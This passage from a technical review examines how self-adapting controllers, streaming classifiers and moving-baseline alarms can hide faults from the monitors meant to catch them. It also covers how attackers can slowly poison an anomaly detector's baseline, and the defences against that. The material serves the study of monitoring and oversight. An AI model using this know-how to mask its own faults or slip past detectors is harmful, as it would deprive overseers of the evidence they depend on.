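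Engineers can also count the frequencies in the input. The response to a constant input gives one equation, and the response to a sine wave gives two, because it has both a size and a delay. A model with n parameters therefore needs at least n/2 sine waves of different frequencies (five for ten parameters), or slightly fewer if the input also has a constant part.

In the example, a small variation in the input is enough to identify both parameters. If the input alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, the output alternates between 1.93 and 2.07, and the two steps give two different equations whose only solution is b = 1 and c = 0.5. The variation causes a ripple of about 3% in the output. If measurement noise were of similar size, the estimator would need many cycles to average it out.

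### The worst case without excitation

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, asked how bad the hidden error can become and proved a limit that applies to a wide class of algorithms. The algorithm has to find the true parameters when the data are rich and free of disturbances, and it has to keep its estimates within some known range. Both are properties that an engineer would want. Tsakalis showed that, for any such algorithm and any disturbance limit, however small, some sequence of inputs and disturbances produces prediction errors that keep returning to:

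largest input × greatest distance between the truth and any allowed estimate

plus the size of the disturbance itself. The first term does not shrink as the disturbance does.

The proof uses a disturbance to make one process look like another. Suppose that a process multiplies its input by 1, that the allowed estimates run from 0 to 5, and that disturbances never exceed 0.01. If the input stays within 0.0025 of zero, a disturbance within that limit can make the output exactly five times the input. The data are then identical to those from a healthy process with a multiplier of 5, so the estimate must converge to 5. When the input jumps to 1, the model predicts an output of 5 but the actual output is 1, an error of 4. If the disturbances are half as large, halving the initial input produces the same final error.

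Tsakalis also covers the case in which the process itself changes. If the true parameters drift while the input is too weak to reveal it, the estimator is "blind" to the change, and the error appears only when the input grows again, even without a disturbance. This result is the closest to hidden faults, because the drift can be a real deterioration that nobody sees while the input is weak.

These are worst cases, and the disturbance in the proof follows the input more precisely than seems realistic. But Tsakalis produced the same behaviour in a simulation where the disturbance was a limited extra feedback from the output. The controller had two adjustable parameters, with correct values of 1 and −1. For 85 time units, the reference signal was weak and the disturbance drove the parameters towards 1 and 4. The disturbance then stopped and the reference stepped up to 1 for 15 units. The parameters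 now made the loop unstable, and the output burst at the start of each 15-unit period. The bursts did not fade as the cycle repeated.

### Poor excitation is not the only cause

Persistent excitation does not always prevent bursts, although Anderson's explanation suggests that it does. Åström's one-parameter system bursts even though its steady output of 1 is persistently exciting for one parameter. España and Praly draw the same lesson from their version. The reference can satisfy the formal condition and still have too little energy relative to the disturbance, because the definition requires only that δ be above zero.

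Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, showed that the frequencies matter as well as the strength. An estimator changes a parameter according to how the error correlates with the signal that the parameter multiplies. If parts of the process that the model omits delay the error by more than a quarter of a cycle, the correlation has the wrong sign and the estimator moves the parameter the wrong way. For a single parameter, slow adaptation is stable if this sum over all the frequencies in the signal is positive, and unstable if it is negative:

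power at the frequency × real part of the process's response at that frequency

For a process with two lags of one second each, the real part of the response is 0.48 at 0.5 radians per second and −0.12 at 2 radians per second. If the signal contains one sine wave at each frequency, the parameter drifts away once the faster wave has more than four times the power of the slower one. Adapting more slowly does not prevent this, because the power-weighted sum of the real parts keeps the same sign. Filtering out the harmful frequencies works if the engineer knows which they are. The result holds for periodic signals and, in adaptive control, only close to normal operation.

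Åström describes another mechanism, which does not require drift. Sensor noise passes through the estimator into the controller's settings, so the loop multiplies its own output by a randomly varying number. In the simplest model, the variance of the output is proportional to 1/(2 − r), where r is the strength of the noise in the settings. The variance doubles as r goes from 0 to 1, reaches twenty times its original value at r = 1.9, and becomes infinite at r = 2. Well before r reaches 2, the output has far more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so a long run of small excursions is weak evidence that the next one will be small.

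The disagreement is partly about what counts as enough excitation. Åström's earlier *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) gave excitation a major role, but through its interaction with disturbances and with whatever the model omits. Tsakalis traces the problem to the algorithms' shared goal of minimising prediction error, because very wrong parameters can give almost perfect predictions when the input is weak. Richer input helps under all of these accounts, but none of them supports treating the formal excitation condition as a guarantee.

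### The standard repairs and their costs

Engineers have several ways to stop the estimates from wandering. The table shows the simplest ones applied to Åström's example with a = 0.9, using the equations above. With no repair, the output settles at 1.00 and the estimate at 2.40.

| Repair | Rule used in the example | Output at rest | Estimate at rest | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation off | m stays at 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.50 | all correction of the model |
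| Dead zone | ignore residuals below 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.77 | accuracy within the zone |
| Leakage | m moves 1% of the way back to 1.5 at each step | 1.09 | 2.25 | an exact fit, even to a harmless change |
| Projection | m may not exceed 2.2 | 1.12 | 2.20 | the ability to follow the process beyond the limit |

Each repair leaves some of the fault's effect in the output, where an overseer can see it. Engineers usually treat this remaining error as a drawback of robustness, but it is also evidence of the fault, and full adaptation removes that evidence.

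The right threshold for a dead zone depends on the largest disturbance, which the engineer may not know. España and Praly calculated that to keep the estimate in the stable region from any starting point within it, the threshold has to equal the size of the push plus the size of the target. In Åström's example the sum is 1.9, almost twice the target. Smaller thresholds can work from a good starting point. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but let the error come close to 2 in periods when the target was only 1. A dead zone also doesn't protect against bursts when the process itself changes during a quiet period.

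Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, single out leakage among the repairs to the estimator because it doesn't require a known range for the parameters. But Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that leakage alone can cause the bursts it was meant to prevent. Åström's process suggests how. If the leak pulls m towards 0 instead of 1.5, m falls during quiet operation because the data do nothing to counteract the leak. Below 0.5, the controller is too weak to hold an unstable process, and the output grows rapidly until the data restore m. Rey, Bitmead and Johnson (1991), in *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage*, found bursting with leakage in three unrelated applications, including echo cancellation, when the input was not persistently exciting.

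Projection keeps the estimates within a range the engineer has judged safe, so the engineer has to know that range in advance. Under Tsakalis's bound, bursts can still be large if the range is wide. His remedy shrinks the range as data arrive by discarding parameter values that could not have produced the measurements under any permitted disturbance. In his simulation, this kept the bursts small and still brought the error to zero once the disturbance stopped. The method needs a reliable limit on the disturbance at every moment, including during start-up. If the limit is wrong, the algorithm can end up discarding every value and have to start again. Like the dead zone, the method does not solve the problem of a process that keeps changing.

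Adding a test signal addresses the cause instead of the symptom, but it causes extra movement in the process for as long as the protection lasts. The signal also has to be strong relative to the disturbances and at frequencies where the model is accurate.

Karafyllis and Krstic avoid estimation altogether. Their controller has a single adjustable gain, which rises when the output strays beyond a chosen zone and never falls. They prove that the gain does not drift and that the state of the process ends up close to its target, within a distance the engineer can choose. The proof needs no known limits on the parameters or disturbances, but it requires that the disturbances act through the same channels as the control action and that the engineer knows which way each control input pushes. A fault therefore cannot produce a wrong model, but an overseer has no model to inspect. An overseer can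 tell from a higher gain that something pushed the process off target at some point, but not what it was.

### Estimates as fault detectors

Fault diagnosis uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. If the data are rich enough to determine the parameters, a change in an estimate is a direct sign of a change in the process. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* distinguishes additive faults, such as a sensor that reads too high by a constant amount, from multiplicative faults, which change a parameter of the process. Parameter estimation is especially suitable for multiplicative faults, but usually needs excitation of the input.

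Åström's push is an additive fault, but his estimator wrongly registered it as a multiplicative one because m was the only number it could change. Adding a second unknown, a, for the push is not enough while the output stays at 1, because the data then determine only the sum m + a, which is 2.4. If the target sometimes moves to 2, the same calculation at that level gives 2 × m + a = 3.9. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives m = 1.5, so a = 0.9. The estimates now show that the process is unchanged and that a constant push of 0.9 has appeared. The controller can still cancel the push, and the overseer can identify the fault as well as detect it.

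The process with the ratio b/c benefits in the same way. If its actuator lost 30% of its strength, the alternating input would produce estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, which point to the actuator rather than the leak. This partly solves the remaining problem with charts of the control action, which can show that a controller is compensating but not what it is compensating for.

So the estimates can hide a fault or expose it, depending mostly on the data and on whether the model can represent the fault. Even the misleading value of 2.4 would have warned someone who compared it with 1.5, though it would have sent them to look for the wrong cause. Without excitation, the estimates are unreliable, since they can drift while the process is healthy and stay constant while it changes. A later section discusses whether deployed language models have any counterpart to excitation.

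### Learning that stops too early

A burst at least reveals that an estimate is wrong. In some systems, a wrong estimate leads to actions that produce no evidence against it, so it can last indefinitely. Keskin and Zeevi study this problem, called incomplete learning, in settings such as pricing and drug dosing.

In their basic example, the response to an action x is the true sensitivity, 2.5, times x, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. After each response, the decision maker estimates the sensitivity by least squares from all the data so far and sets the next action to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate happens to reach 1, the next action is 0. The response is then pure noise, the estimate does not change, and the next action is 0 again.

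An estimate need not land on exactly 1 to get stuck. Its error equals:

the sum of (action × noise) / the sum of (action²)

The denominator measures how much information has accumulated. When the estimate is near 1, the actions are tiny and add almost nothing to either sum, so the estimate barely moves and the following actions are tiny too. Keskin and Zeevi proved that the estimate converges to the wrong value with positive probability. Of 2,000 simulated runs, 20% settled at 1 instead of 2.5 and were still there after 30,000 periods.

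One of their models applies this to a shop that sets a price p. Expected sales are proportional to p raised to the power −θ, where θ measures how sensitive customers are to price. The shop knows its expected sales at a price of 1 but not θ. If each item costs 0.5, the most profitable price is 0.5 × θ/(θ − 1), which is 1 if θ is 2 and 0.75 if θ is 3. Suppose θ is 3 but the shop's estimate has reached 2. The shop charges 1, and at that price expected sales are the same for every value of θ. Its forecasts are therefore right on average, so a monitor that checks forecasts against sales raises no alarm, even though the shop earns about 16% less than it could.

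A change in the customers would also go unnoticed. If θ rose from 3 to 4, sales at a price of 1 would not change. When Keskin and Zeevi moved the true sensitivity slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5 in their basic example, 20% of the runs again settled at 1. The estimate gets unstuck only if the true value keeps moving away faster than a critical rate, and few real quantities do that for long.

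The usual remedy is forced exploration, which means sometimes departing from the apparently best action to see what happens. This serves as a test signal, but it requires the shop to sometimes charge a price that it expects to earn less. The information may not be worth the lost earnings. Rothschild, from whom Keskin and Zeevi took the term "incomplete learning", showed in 1974 that a decision maker who weighs future benefits correctly can still, with some probability, fail to find the best option.

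The problem disappears when prior knowledge rules out the uninformative estimate. A shop that knows θ is at least 2.2 would keep its estimate above that limit, never settle on a price of 1 and eventually learn the true value. Keskin and Zeevi propose estimating from a limited window of recent data, whose length the algorithm adjusts. Near the uninformative point, a short window contains little information, so noise can move the estimate far enough away that the actions become informative again. They prove that this avoids incomplete learning without forced exploration, both when the true value is fixed and when it changes slowly. The resulting estimates are less steady than estimates from all the data.

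## Adaptive classifiers and the alarms that read their errors

A classifier that keeps learning in use resembles a self-tuning controller. A fraud detector, for example, labels each card payment as legitimate or fraudulent, later receives the correct label and updates itself. The obvious way to supervise it is to count its errors and sound an alarm when they increase, but the classifier learns from the same errors. When fraudsters change their habits, the error rate jumps and then falls as the classifier learns the new pattern, so the alarm has only a short time to detect the change. A chart that monitors the output of a controlled process has the same limitation.

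Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, measured whether the alarm or the recovery comes first. They found that a fast-adapting classifier can recover before a common type of alarm has enough evidence to go off. Beyond a certain point, larger changes are harder to detect than smaller ones.

### A forest that replaces its own trees

*Adaptive Random Forests for Evolving Data Stream Classification*, by Gomes, Bifet and colleagues, introduced the classifier used in most of these experiments. A decision tree puts an item through a series of simple tests, such as whether a payment exceeds $500, until the item reaches an end point, or leaf. Each leaf stores counts of the correct labels of earlier items that reached it, and the tree predicts a label from those counts. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. Each tree gives different random weights to the training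 items and considers only a random selection of features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes.

An adaptive random forest changes in two ways. The first is incremental learning, in which the trees update the counts at their leaves whenever a correct label arrives and sometimes add a new test. The second is replacing whole trees. Each tree has its own drift detector, which compares the tree's recent errors with its earlier ones. If they differ somewhat, the forest starts training a new tree in the background. If the difference grows large enough, the new tree replaces the old one. Gomes and colleagues train the replacement in advance because a tree that has seen no data would make the forest less accurate.

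A forest with many trees reacts faster because the first replacement comes as soon as the fastest detector responds. If ten detectors were independent and had memoryless delays, the first response would come ten times sooner on average than with a single detector. Real trees share the same data and are not independent, but after a severe shift, the ten-tree forest of Minato and colleagues still made its first replacement about eight times sooner on average than a single adaptive tree.

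### An alarm that adds up excess errors

A cumulative-sum alarm keeps a running total of errors beyond the usual number. Let e(t) be 1 if the classifier's prediction at step t is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let p be the normal error rate and δ a small tolerance. The total S then follows the rule:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − p − δ)

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold, λ. In normal operation, each step subtracts the tolerance, δ, on average, so S stays near zero. If a shift raises the error rate by Δe, the error jump, each step then adds Δe − δ on average, and the alarm sounds after about λ/(Δe − δ) steps. With λ = 50, δ = 0.01 and Δe = 0.33, that is 50/0.32, or about 156 steps.

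The running total lets this alarm detect a small but lasting rise in errors that no single measurement would reveal. It also makes the alarm depend on errors that last.

### Which comes first

Minato and colleagues created a simple artificial task in which each item is a pair of random numbers, labeled by whether their sum is above zero. At a chosen moment, this threshold rises. Items whose sums lie between the old and new thresholds now have the opposite label, so a larger shift causes a larger jump in error, up to almost 0.5.

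The forest recovered so fast that the usual way of measuring a shift, averaging the errors over a period after the change, gave only 0.02 when the true jump was about 0.50. The researchers therefore had to calculate each jump from the task itself.

For a jump of 0.33, their fitted formula predicts the first tree replacement after about 55 steps, roughly 100 steps before the alarm is due to fire. With a threshold of 50, the alarm missed the shift in all 100 runs.

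They also proved a limit on the alarm's chances. Let W be the number of steps for which the extra errors last, and let s be the running total when the shift begins. If the threshold is higher than the evidence the alarm can expect to collect, then:

chance of an alarm during those W steps ≤ W × exp(−2 × [λ − s − (Δe − δ) × W]² / W)

The bracket contains the shortfall, which is the threshold minus both the starting total and the expected evidence. Only a chance run of extra errors can make up the shortfall, and long runs are very improbable. The alarm misses the shift with probability at least 1 minus this figure.

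In the example, if the extra errors last 80 steps, the chance of an alarm is below 1 in 30,000. If they last 100 steps, it is at most 15%. At 120 steps the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer limits the chance of an alarm. The proof assumes the extra errors stay constant for W steps and then stop, but in practice they fade. It also covers only the period before recovery. Given enough time, random errors will push the total over any threshold, but an alarm at that point would not show whether or when a shift occurred.

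### Ordinary learning removes most of the evidence

Tree replacement removes very little of the error after a shift, even though it looks like the forest's main response. Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams from the moment of change with different parts of the forest switched off. Compared with a completely frozen forest, incremental learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in extra errors, the first replacement for 0.71%, and later replacements for 0.56%.

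Even so, replacements caused the alarm to miss many more shifts. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33, it detected 49 of 100 shifts when all replacements were blocked, 18 when only the first was allowed, and none when the forest worked normally.

These results are compatible because so few errors are enough to set off the alarm. Over 4,000 steps, a frozen forest would make about 1,320 extra errors after its error rate jumped by 0.33. A share of 0.71% is about nine errors, nearly a fifth of the 50 needed to reach the threshold. When the total is close to the threshold, those nine can determine whether the alarm goes off.

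An overseer who logs only the large, visible changes, such as tree replacements, will miss the leaf updates that remove almost all of the error. River, the software library used in the experiments, counts tree replacements, so an overseer could chart them as an engineer charts a control action. But the count is noisy, because the forest also replaces a tree about once every 170 steps when nothing has changed.

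### Why larger shifts can be harder to detect

With the threshold lowered to 25, the alarm missed every shift that raised the error by less than 0.11, because the signal was too weak. It did best when the increase was near 0.33, missing 8% of shifts, but it missed 96% when the increase was 0.50.

The evidence available to the alarm depends on both the size of the error jump and how long the errors last. The running total peaked at about 33 on average for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, but at only 19 for a jump of 0.50. The larger jump adds twice as much evidence per step as a jump of 0.25, but the total still peaks lower because the forest recovers faster. The peak of 19 corresponds to only about 40 steps of full-size errors, compared with about 140 for the peak of 33.

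A threshold of 50 is above the average peak for every size of shift, so that alarm almost never sounded. A threshold of 8 is below nearly all the peaks and reliably caught jumps above 0.15, but it causes too many false alarms when the classifier makes errors in normal operation.

Even when the alarm detects a shift, it may sound late. In one set of runs with a threshold of 25, the alarm sounded more than 95% of the time, but in 88% of runs the forest had replaced a tree before the alarm sounded.

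Minato and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by simulation. The engineer simulates shifts of every size that matters, records the peak of the running total each time, and sets the threshold low enough that at least 95% of the peaks exceed it. For error jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, this gave a threshold of about 21.9, which also kept false alarms within the permitted rate. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold met both requirements, and extending the range to 0.50 made the calibration unreliable. The method also requires the engineer to know roughly what shifts to expect.

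This may explain why researchers had not noticed the problem earlier. SEA, a classic test for such systems, produces jumps of at most 0.21. In that range, an adaptive forest with a threshold of 25 detects shifts well and raises fewer false alarms than a single tree.

### Missed shifts and floods of alarms

The researchers then used ProteuS, which generates artificial financial data modelled on four exchange-traded funds, to create 1,080 streams, each with one change in market behaviour. The table shows how many of these changes each combination of classifier and alarm detected. The single tree also learns from new data, but it has no drift detector and adapts little once it has settled. The windowed alarm is explained below.

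| Classifier | Alarm | Changes detected, out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | cumulative | 932 |
| Adaptive forest | cumulative | 0 |
| Non-adaptive forest | cumulative | 913 |
| Adaptive forest | windowed | 1,063 |
| Non-adaptive forest | windowed | 959 |

The failure also occurred with another alarm and with another adaptive ensemble. EDDM, which also accumulates evidence from errors, detected 882 changes with the single tree and none with the adaptive forest. The cumulative alarm also detected no changes when Streaming Random Patches, a different adaptive ensemble, replaced the forest.

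The opposite happened on noisier data. The INSECTS benchmark is built from real sensor recordings of insects, and the classifiers misclassify 16% to 26% of them even before a change. On one of its streams, which contains a single gradual change, the alarm sounded 7 times with the single tree and 86 times with the adaptive forest.

Minato and colleagues attribute the excess alarms to unnecessary tree replacements. Random errors trigger a tree's drift detector, an undertrained tree takes over, and its mistakes set off the external alarm. An overseer who receives 86 alarms for one real change will probably stop investigating them, so the real change may go unnoticed even though it triggered an alarm. Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers allowed only one false alarm, no more than a third of the alarms were correct.

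The evidence from real data is limited, however. Of the six real streams tested, the three bank fraud streams had almost no change in the error rate, and a fourth had a mix of rises and falls that the alarm could not track with either classifier. The 86 alarms all came from one fixed stream, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### Alarms that compare windows

The windowed alarm in the table is ADWIN, which the forest also uses inside each tree. It keeps a window of recent errors, splits it into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. A short burst of errors can trigger it, so the forest's recovery does not necessarily prevent detection. Adaptation defeats only alarms that require errors to persist. ADWIN's 1,063 detections are the strongest evidence that adaptation does not defeat alarms in general.

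The alarms in the table had different false-alarm rates, so their counts are not directly comparable. Windowed alarms also have weaknesses. On the INSECTS stream with one gradual change, the windowed alarm on the adaptive forest scored 0.06 on a scale that combines missed changes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The cumulative alarm on the single tree scored 0.25. Another windowed alarm, KSWIN, detected every change in the financial data, but it raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand steps on simulated streams with a steady background of errors.

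Software settings also affect how many shifts the alarm misses. By default, River runs the external ADWIN check only once every 32 steps. With this default, and with the forest's own detectors running at every step, the external alarm missed more than half of the shifts with jumps above 0.35. When both the detectors and the external check ran at every step, the alarm missed fewer than 5% of shifts with jumps above 0.30. An engineer who keeps the default could lose most of the alarm's value without seeing any sign of it.

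Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Window Dilemma*. A windowed alarm compares two samples, and the difference it finds depends on where the window is divided. In their example, the average of a measurement rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. If the window is split in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, half the true change. Detecting slow changes requires a long window, which delays the detection of sudden changes.

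They add that engineers can seldom check whether a reported change actually happened, because real data do not come with a record of when the world changed. Better accuracy does not prove that a detector works, though researchers often treat it as proof, because a detector that fires often also causes frequent retraining, which can improve accuracy by itself. On a well-known electricity dataset, two simple classifiers with drift detectors were right about 82% of the time, compared with 84.8% for repeating the last correct label.

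### The price of keeping errors visible

The non-adaptive forest in the table combines the votes of many trees but has no drift detectors and never replaces a tree. Its errors persist after a shift, so the cumulative alarm works again. In the artificial task, the alarm caught every shift with a jump of 0.25 or more.

Users get less accurate predictions in exchange for this visibility. After the most severe shift, the non-adaptive forest was right about 74.5% of the time and the adaptive one 98.5%. Giving up this accuracy has no benefit if a suitable windowed alarm is available, since that alarm found more changes with the adaptive forest than with the non-adaptive one.

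Minato and colleagues propose a compromise, using the external alarm to control when the forest may adapt, but they have not tested it. Their results suggest that the alarm would have to hold back incremental learning as well as tree replacements, because blocking replacements alone restored only 49% of detections. Users would then experience more errors until the alarm sounded.

The results also depend on each correct label arriving before the next prediction. Gomes and colleagues point out that labels often arrive late or not at all. Late labels would help the alarm in one respect. Suppose every label arrives 200 steps after the prediction, and the alarm checks the prediction as it was originally made. The forest then makes 200 predictions at the full error rate before it can start learning about the shift. With a jump of 0.33, these predictions provide about 64 units of evidence, enough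 to cross a threshold of 50. But the alarm would not sound until about 356 steps after the shift, and users would receive many more wrong answers than with immediate labels.

Most of the shifts in the artificial task were also abrupt, and all the classifiers were based on trees. Minato and colleagues did not test neural networks that learn from a stream, which they leave for future work. They found that ordinary learning removes most of the error, which is a reason to expect a similar effect in those networks.

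### Whether a recovered classifier needs an alarm

An overseer might reasonably not want an alarm if the classifier has learned the new pattern and is accurate again. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should sound only when performance suffers significantly, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and make deployment more expensive. Their alarm compares the error rate in use with the error rate on a test set from before deployment, and sounds once the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the difference exceeds a preset tolerance. By design, it would not sound if the adaptive forest recovered quickly.

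That choice is sensible if only the classifier's accuracy matters. In the fraud example, though, a new pattern of payments may mean that a criminal group has found a weakness elsewhere in the bank. Other models that use the same data may not have recovered. The labels treated as correct may also be wrong. The classifier has then learned to reproduce mistakes, and its measured accuracy reflects how well it reproduces them. In all of these cases, the overseer still needs to know what changed, even though the classifier's measured accuracy has recovered.

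An alarm meant to detect poor performance can ignore any change from which the classifier recovers. An alarm meant to detect a changed environment needs a signal that the classifier's learning cannot remove, such as the errors a frozen copy of the classifier makes on the same items.

### Alarms with moving baselines

The alarms described so far use a fixed normal error rate while the classifier adapts. River's version of the cumulative alarm compares errors with their running average, so its baseline also moves, like the self-adjusting thresholds in Azure Monitor.

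A common baseline is the exponentially weighted moving average. At each step, the baseline b moves a fraction r of the way towards the latest measurement y:

b(t+1) = b(t) + r × [y(t) − b(t)]

Suppose that y rises by s at every step. Let g(t) = y(t) − b(t) be the gap between the measurement and the baseline, which is the quantity the alarm checks. The next measurement is s higher, and the baseline has moved up by r × g(t), so:

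g(t+1) = g(t) + s − r × g(t) = (1 − r) × g(t) + s

The gap stops changing when r × g equals s, so it settles at s/r. With r = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the gap settles at 2. An alarm that sounds at a gap of 3 would stay silent however long the rise continued, even though the measurement rises by 100 units every 1,000 steps. The fastest rise the alarm would miss is r times its limit, or 0.15 per step.

The equation has the same form as the one for integral control with a growing fault. Here, though, adaptation conceals the fault instead of compensating for it, because the measurement itself keeps rising.

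Sudden changes are easier to detect, but only for a short time. If the measurement jumps by 4, the alarm sounds at once, but the gap falls below 3 after six steps. An overseer who checks later sees a normal reading even though the measurement has not come back down.

A slower baseline lets the alarm detect more faults. With r = 0.01, the gap would eventually reach 10, and the alarm would sound after about 36 steps of the same rise. But a slower baseline takes longer to adjust to harmless changes. After a jump of 10, the alarm stays on for 24 steps with r = 0.05 and for 120 steps with r = 0.01. If the baseline were an average of all past data, beginning with 1,000 steps of normal operation, the alarm would stay on for more than 2,300 steps. The alarm can't distinguish a slow fault from slow, harmless change at any value of r, because the baseline responds to both in the same way.

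#### Leaving a gap before the baseline

Health agencies look for disease outbreaks by comparing the latest case count with recent counts, but an outbreak that has already begun can raise this baseline. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* describes alarms that partly correct for this with a two-day guard period, which keeps the most recent data out of a seven-day baseline.

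*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for a widely known family of such alarms, the Early Aberration Reporting System. The C1 alarm subtracts the average of the previous seven counts from the latest count and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those seven. C2 does the same but skips the two counts just before the latest one. Both alarms sound when the result exceeds 3.

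Suppose that cases rise by the same number, s, every day for long enough to fill the baseline. For C1, the latest count is then 4 × s above the baseline average, and the rise gives the baseline counts a standard deviation of 2.16 × s. C1 is therefore 4/2.16, or 1.85. For C2, the difference grows to 6 × s, so C2 is 6/2.16, or 2.78. Neither reaches 3, so neither alarm would detect a perfectly steady rise at this stage, however steep, because the rise increases both the baseline average and the range that the alarm treats as normal.

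The C3 alarm adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on the last three days, and sounds when the total passes 2. For the same steady rise, the total is about 5.3, so C3 sounds. Real counts vary randomly, which widens the baseline further and can prevent all three alarms from sounding during a gentle rise. But the calculation shows that adding evidence over several days can detect a trend that each day's comparison misses.

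*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a more cautious design, with a 50-day baseline, a 10-day gap and a filter that corrects suspected outbreak values before they enter the baseline. Like the heat pump tool's rule about faulty days, the filter acts only on values that exceed its limit. The system's control charts also use the difference between each day's count and the count a week earlier, which removes weekly patterns. A steady rise in counts produces a constant difference, which the charts cannot detect once the baseline consists entirely of days from the rise.

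#### Tests that bet against normality

Some newer monitors use a more formal method, the conformal test martingale. The monitor gives each new item a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error, and calculates what share of the comparison scores are at least as high. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the shares are uneven.

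One simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 minus the share, so a share of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and 13 such results in a row turn 1 unit into more than 100. If nothing has changed, the money has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, so overseers can check the monitor as often as they like without getting more false alarms than planned.

If the comparison scores include past data from deployment, the monitor's baseline moves. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the evidence of a shift can then shrink again as the shifted data become the "new normal". In their simulations, the tests consistently detected only sharp shifts. They often missed slow ones and responded much the same whether a slow shift was harmful or harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend comparing the error rate with its fixed value from before deployment instead. This requires correct labels, although it can work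 with labels that arrive late and cover only some of the items.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the useful part of adaptation. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from hospital records. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the model should still work well, because its original data included many of them. The monitor adapts by giving more weight to young adults' records in its comparison data. If their share of patients rises from 20% to 60%, each of their records counts three times as much.

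Reweighting cannot help if the new patients are much older than anyone in the original data, so the evidence builds up and the alarm sounds. The alarm also sounds if a new infection makes children sicker than the model predicts, because the relation between age and risk has changed even though the patients' ages have not. A second test checks only the inputs, so the monitor can distinguish these two causes.

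This monitor adapts more narrowly than a moving average does. It can adjust to a different mix of familiar patients, but not to a new relation between patients and outcomes. Prinster and colleagues report better results than existing methods on real data sets. The method still needs correct labels, and an overseer who cares about changes in the patient mix would have to look at the second test, because the main alarm is designed to ignore them.

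### When someone shifts the baseline on purpose

The slow changes above happen by accident, but in security, an attacker may try to change what a detector treats as normal. An adaptive baseline tolerates gradual change best. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) warn in *Learn to Adapt* that a detector that retrains itself can record slowly manipulated data as normal.

The amount of past data a detector keeps strongly affects how much data an attacker needs to shift it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector that flags any item too far from the average of past data. If the detector keeps all past data, each new item counts for less than the one before, and the amount of data an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move. If it keeps only a fixed amount, the data needed grows only in proportion to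 that distance. They concluded that a detector with limited memory is not secure without further protection. But a detector with unlimited memory also becomes slow to adjust to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of adapting.

Their analysis supports two limits on an attacker. One is a cap on the share of the training data that any party can supply. Normal data then keep pulling the average back, so the attacker can move it only a certain distance, however long the attack lasts. With a share of 10%, the average moves by at most about 11% of the radius of the region that the detector accepts as normal. This assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal data. The cap also requires knowing which data come from the same party.

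The other limit is to stop learning when the detector flags too many normal items, because moving the baseline towards an attack also moves it away from some legitimate activity. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. This delay slows adaptation, and a harmless change in activity can also raise the false-alarm rate and stop the learning just when the baseline should be updated.

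Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage an attacker can do, even one who can watch the system learn and respond at every step. They do this for systems that estimate an average and for simple linear classifiers, and leave more complex models to future work. Their defences add random noise to the learning or use regularisation, which pulls the estimate towards a fixed value. Regularisation works much like leakage in an adaptive controller and similarly reduces everyday accuracy, which the engineer has to weigh against a lower worst-case loss. In their introductory example, a regularisation strength of 0.1 makes the estimate settle about 9% below the true average even when nobody is attacking.

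Kuppa and Le-Khac built a drift detector for security data that compares new items with the known categories both individually and as groups. They report that it remained stable when 20% of the test items in each category were manipulated, while the methods they compared it with became much less accurate. They tested it on only two data sets and the kinds of manipulation they simulated, so their result, unlike the calculations of Bose and colleagues, does not establish a limit on what a different attacker could do.

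Switching off adaptation does not remove the risk entirely. If the data that engineers collect before deployment already contain manipulated or faulty behaviour, a frozen detector will classify that behaviour as normal from the first day. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on industrial detectors concentrated on attacks during online learning and did not fully cover this kind of contamination.

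## Adaptation without labels

The adaptive classifiers in the previous section learn from correct labels, and an alarm can use the same labels to count their errors. Many deployed models never receive labels. A hospital's image classifier, for example, may process thousands of scans that nobody labels. Test-time adaptation lets such a model update itself using only its inputs. Without labels, an overseer has to judge the model mostly by its outputs, which adaptation directly changes.

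In *Tent* (2020), Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced TENT, the starting point for much of the later work. An image classifier gives each possible class a probability, and TENT measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy:

H = −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + …)

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. For three classes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. If the model becomes more confident and gives them 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, it falls to 0.39.

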